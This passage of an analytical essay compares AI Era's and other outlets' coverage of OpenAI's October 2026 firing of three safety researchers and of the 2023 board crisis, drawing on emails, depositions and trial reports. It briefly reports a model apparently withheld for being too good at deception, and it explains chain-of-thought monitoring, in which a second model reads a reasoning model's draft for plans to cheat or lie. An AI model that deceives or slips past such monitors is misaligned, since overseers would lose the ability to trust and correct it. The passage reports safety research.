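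The dismissals of October 2026 were closer to the earlier disputes, and AI Era's own coverage of them is available. It published *奥特曼开掉3人，OpenAI又出大事了* (2026), roughly "Altman sacks three people, and OpenAI is in big trouble again", on the morning of 2 October, Beijing time. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The headline attributes the dismissals to Altman personally, while the statement quoted in the article is in the company's name and does not mention him.

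AI Era opened by reporting that OpenAI had just halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was too good at deception, and added that the company had now sacked the people who could see through it. The opening invites readers to connect the two events and see OpenAI as hypocritical, but it does not claim that OpenAI fired the three because of their research. The Chinese financial outlet Yicai had covered what was apparently the same delay more favourably, under a headline about safety becoming a core priority for leading AI companies.

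The body of the article is more careful than its opening. AI Era explained that the first reports on X described the three as having left, and that a news report around midday on 1 October described them as fired. It then quoted at length OpenAI's explanation that an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside the company's procedures, in breach of its policies, and damaged the trust on which its work depends. Citing unnamed foreign media, AI Era added that some of the information allegedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, and that the recipient was an outside organisation that tests AI models.

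It also described the researchers' backgrounds. Korbak and Wang had worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, Korbak had also worked at Anthropic, and Balesni had worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact when two outside organisations, Redwood Research and METR, investigated the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Dealing with outside evaluators was therefore evidently part of his job, though this does not settle whether he followed the rules for sharing information with them.

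AI Era also explained chain-of-thought monitoring, the subject of a paper to which all three had contributed. A reasoning model writes a long draft before it gives its final answer, and a second model reads the draft for signs that the first is planning to cheat or lie. AI Era said the paper's core finding was that models often write down their bad intentions openly, in phrases such as "let's hack it". Those phrases came from earlier tests, however, and the paper mainly argued that developers should use and preserve this kind of monitoring while it works.

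AI Era's article appeared a week before the researchers published their own account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that by 9 October they had accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Yicai's *三名遭解雇安全研究员发布联名公开信 OpenAI回应* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that its investigation had found more than the three researchers had disclosed in their open letter, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI also said it was completing an agreement with outside safety evaluators. The dispute resembles Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, since he later said his alleged leak was a document about safety measures that he had shared with outside researchers for comment.

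AI Era presented the 2026 dismissals as a conflict between a company and the people who check its models, much as other writers had presented the resignations of 2024. To establish the researchers' standing, it noted in a subheading that Hinton and Sutskever had publicly backed their work. Eight months earlier, AI Era had published an article attributing Sutskever's part in Altman's firing to jealousy.

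## The 2026 retelling and the court record

On 22 February 2026, AI Era attributed the board crisis to Sutskever's jealousy of Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist, and to a shortage of computing power, rather than to a clash over AI safety.

The evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk, who had donated $38 million, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission in order to enrich people like Altman. He also sued Microsoft. In American civil cases each side can make the other hand over internal documents, which is how a Microsoft executive's email from the weekend of the crisis became public more than two years later.

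### One email, several headlines

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent the email on the morning of Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after the firing. The heading in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) lists five recipients, including the chief executive, Satya Nadella. But Scott was writing to the first of them, Frank Shaw, who ran Microsoft's communications and had to explain the crisis to other people. He began by offering to help Shaw with the timeline.

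Scott offered "our best understanding of what was going on". He thought Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over several issues, and named two: competition for GPUs between OpenAI's researchers and the teams that ran its products, and Altman's promotion of Pachocki, which Scott believed Sutskever had found hard to accept.

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing power, so he would have known how badly OpenAI's researchers wanted more, but he worked for a different company from Sutskever and was inferring how Sutskever felt about a colleague. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI and, by the end of that day, Altman's prospective employer, so an explanation based on Sutskever's wounded pride suited it better than one based on Altman's conduct.

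But Scott had not always taken OpenAI's side. In a 2018 email, after learning that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm, he asked colleagues whether its big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open research effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". GeekWire quoted the email from a batch of Microsoft documents in the case, and cautioned that the batch was a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. Scott's November 2023 email is also only a small part of the record, and he wrote it before any director had testified.

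Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes company correspondence from public records, ran the 2023 email on 1 February 2026 under a heading about why the board "really" fired Altman. The newsletter was thus already presenting Scott's best understanding as the true story. AI Era's article listed two references, a post on X and an article on OfficeChai, an Indian business site. AI Era's readers therefore got one executive's inference after others had retold it, and readers of the English version also got it in translation.

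Other editors read the same email differently. *Why Sam Altman was fired*, published by an Indian trade site, said in its headline that the email revealed a failure by the board, and opened by saying that the fight was over GPUs, not AI "going rogue". It said Scott described a mixture of resource wars, bruised egos and a board unequal to its job. AI Era gave prominence to jealousy, the hardest of these explanations to check.

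*The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* had already given Chinese readers the GPU explanation on Zhihu, on the day Scott wrote his email. The agreement between the two accounts makes a dispute over chips more credible, though both writers were outsiders and may have heard the same gossip. A dispute over chips could also have been about safety, since safety researchers needed chips too.

### Who removed Altman

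The English text of AI Era's article contains some factual errors, including the statement that Sutskever left OpenAI in March 2024. He left in May, as Hetzner reported at the time. A translator may have introduced the wrong month. When a lawyer suggested May 2024 to Sutskever under oath, he said he didn't remember but that it "sounds within the range".

A more serious mistake in this version is that Murati and Sutskever oust Altman. Only directors could do that, and Murati was not one. The mistake makes a weakness in the argument harder to see. Jealousy of Pachocki could explain at most one of the four votes against Altman, since D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had no obvious reason to mind who led OpenAI's research.

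Murati was a source for the case against Altman, which may be why a writer named her as one of the people who removed him. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots he gave the directors came from her. Murati has since said that the board asked for feedback and that everything she shared was accurate. According to the Chinese account on Coinlive, she also knew by Thursday evening that she would replace Altman the next day.

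AI Era also simplified Brockman's exit. The directors tried to keep him as president, even though Sutskever had written them a critical memo about him and another about Altman. Coinlive reports that they wanted him to stay because he was so important to the company.

Coinlive adds that Pachocki was among three senior employees who resigned that evening. His loyalty to Altman fits Scott's account of two scientists on opposite sides. Pachocki later got Sutskever's job, which probably made the jealousy story more appealing in hindsight.

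### Sutskever's memo

AI Era could have included Sutskever's own account alongside Scott's. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and the press was reporting his answers by early November, more than three months before AI Era's article.

The questions centred on a 52-page memo that Sutskever had sent to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley in the autumn of 2023. He testified that he had been discussing Altman with them, and that one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He did not send Altman the memo because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear", and he used a self-deleting email because he feared a leak.

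The memo does include a section on Pachocki, in which Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied, had undermined both Sutskever and Murati, and had pitted Pachocki against Sutskever. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked what the lie was, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. This is the best support for AI Era's explanation, but it also makes the quarrel partly about Altman's honesty. Sutskever could have resented Pachocki's promotion and still been right that Altman made incompatible promises to both of them.

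The Pachocki episode was one of many complaints. Another section concerned how Murati was treated after she criticised Altman. Others covered an old conflict in which Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those demands, and thought Altman should have refused them outright.

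The timing suggests that neither of Scott's causes started the dispute. Sutskever testified that by November 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. His doubts therefore went back to about the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when its users had barely begun to compete with researchers for chips. Acting sooner was not feasible, so he waited until several directors had left and the board's majority was not "obviously friendly with Sam". Competition for chips and Pachocki's promotion may have hardened his view, but he seems to have distrusted Altman before either became a serious problem.

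The memo also has weaknesses as evidence. Sutskever repeated a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had passed the claim on from another executive, and Sutskever did not check it. Altman has always denied that Y Combinator fired him. Sutskever also did not interview several of the colleagues he named in the memo, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience, which is close to the criticism some readers took from Scott's email.

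His financial interests make his accusations somewhat more credible, because he had little to gain by damaging OpenAI's chief executive. He still held a stake in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

### The trial

The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, after AI Era's article appeared. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covered Sutskever's testimony of 11 May. The headline suggests a year-long secret investigation, but in his earlier evidence Sutskever described something less organised. He said he had long wanted Altman gone and collected screenshots when the directors asked for them.

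Toner gave the most direct testimony against a single cause. According to Fortune (2026), she said that the directors had discussed a pattern of behaviour among themselves, "so no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She was defending her own decision, but her explanation matches the board's original statement that Altman had not been candid, and it applies to all four votes.

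Altman rejected the accusation in court. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had removed him, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. Even if he did not intend to deceive the directors, they could still have been misinformed.

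KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI and Altman. Musk's suit was about OpenAI's shift from charity to business, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors had good reason to distrust Altman in 2023.

### Safety and trust

The WilmerHale review of March 2024 gave AI Era respectable support for rejecting the safety explanation. But Altman had helped choose the board that commissioned the review. In a text to Nadella during the crisis, he proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as directors, with himself as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation. McCauley later testified that she had worried about Taylor's deference to Altman. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

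Even if the lawyers were right to blame a loss of trust, some of the disputed statements were about safety. The clearest examples come from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from the book, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

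The same excerpt gives an example unrelated to safety. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant that OpenAI's investors would not share in its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from it. To the directors, the fund and the GPT-4 approvals could both be evidence of the same fault. Outside directors cannot test a model themselves, so they depend on the chief executive to tell them whether anyone has. If they stop believing him, they can no longer judge whether a model is safe, even if they have no specific concern about it.

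Sutskever's memo also connected the two. One section alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about the internal safety board that reviewed new models. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. The section is therefore good evidence of what worried Sutskever, but weak evidence that Altman evaded a safety check.

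Sutskever also reportedly worried about who should control AGI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarised an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on the memos. They reported that in 2023 Sutskever told another director he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button". In their account, his doubts had grown as he became convinced that OpenAI was getting close to AGI. Altman told them the criticism came from his tendency to avoid conflict too much, especially early in his career.

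At the trial, Sutskever again connected Altman's conduct to safety, saying it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe development of AGI, according to Arise News. This safety motive differs from the one most writers had in mind in 2023, when they pictured Sutskever wanting to go slower and Altman wanting to go faster. In these remarks he objects to Altman's character, and that objection would apply at any speed. He did not expect Altman's replacement to be a saint either. In his deposition he said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at power, and he compared the choice to one between politicians.

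The directors who voted with Sutskever were not a united safety group. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. They disagreed about Anthropic again on the weekend after the firing, when the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea, that the others were much more supportive and that Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew's report for The Information, mentioned them in its headline.

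Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but in November 2023 he did not, and he signed the letter calling for Altman's return to save the company. Toner's reported answer suggests that she took the mission very seriously, but she gave it after the vote, so it is poor evidence of why she voted as she did.

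AI Era was therefore right that the directors were not simply voting for caution over speed, but it went too far in ruling out safety as a motive. The directors had reason to doubt what Altman told them about safety checks, and Sutskever reportedly doubted that Altman should control AGI.

### TMTPost's reading of the deposition

Another Chinese outlet, TMTPost, which covers technology and business, had already used Musk's lawsuit to reject the safety explanation, and had relied on better evidence. In *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, written for its English edition, Sun (2025) concluded from Sutskever's testimony that "The crisis wasn't ideology. It was governance failure." Sun argued that the directors had stopped trusting their chief executive on important matters and could no longer oversee him.

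Sun overstated the strength of the evidence. He wrote that testimony under oath had turned the charge of lying from speculation into formal legal evidence. But Sutskever testified to what he had believed and written, much of it based on second-hand accounts. Sun also changed the memo's "consistent pattern" of lying to a "persistent" one, and gave the impression that Sutskever had produced the memo for the lawsuit, when he had written it two years earlier.

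Sun and AI Era agreed that the crisis was not about safety, but their explanations favour different men. Sun said that Altman's conduct led the directors to act, while AI Era said that an older researcher could not bear Altman's promotion of a talented younger one. AI Era's version gave readers little reason to ask whether Altman had told his board the truth.
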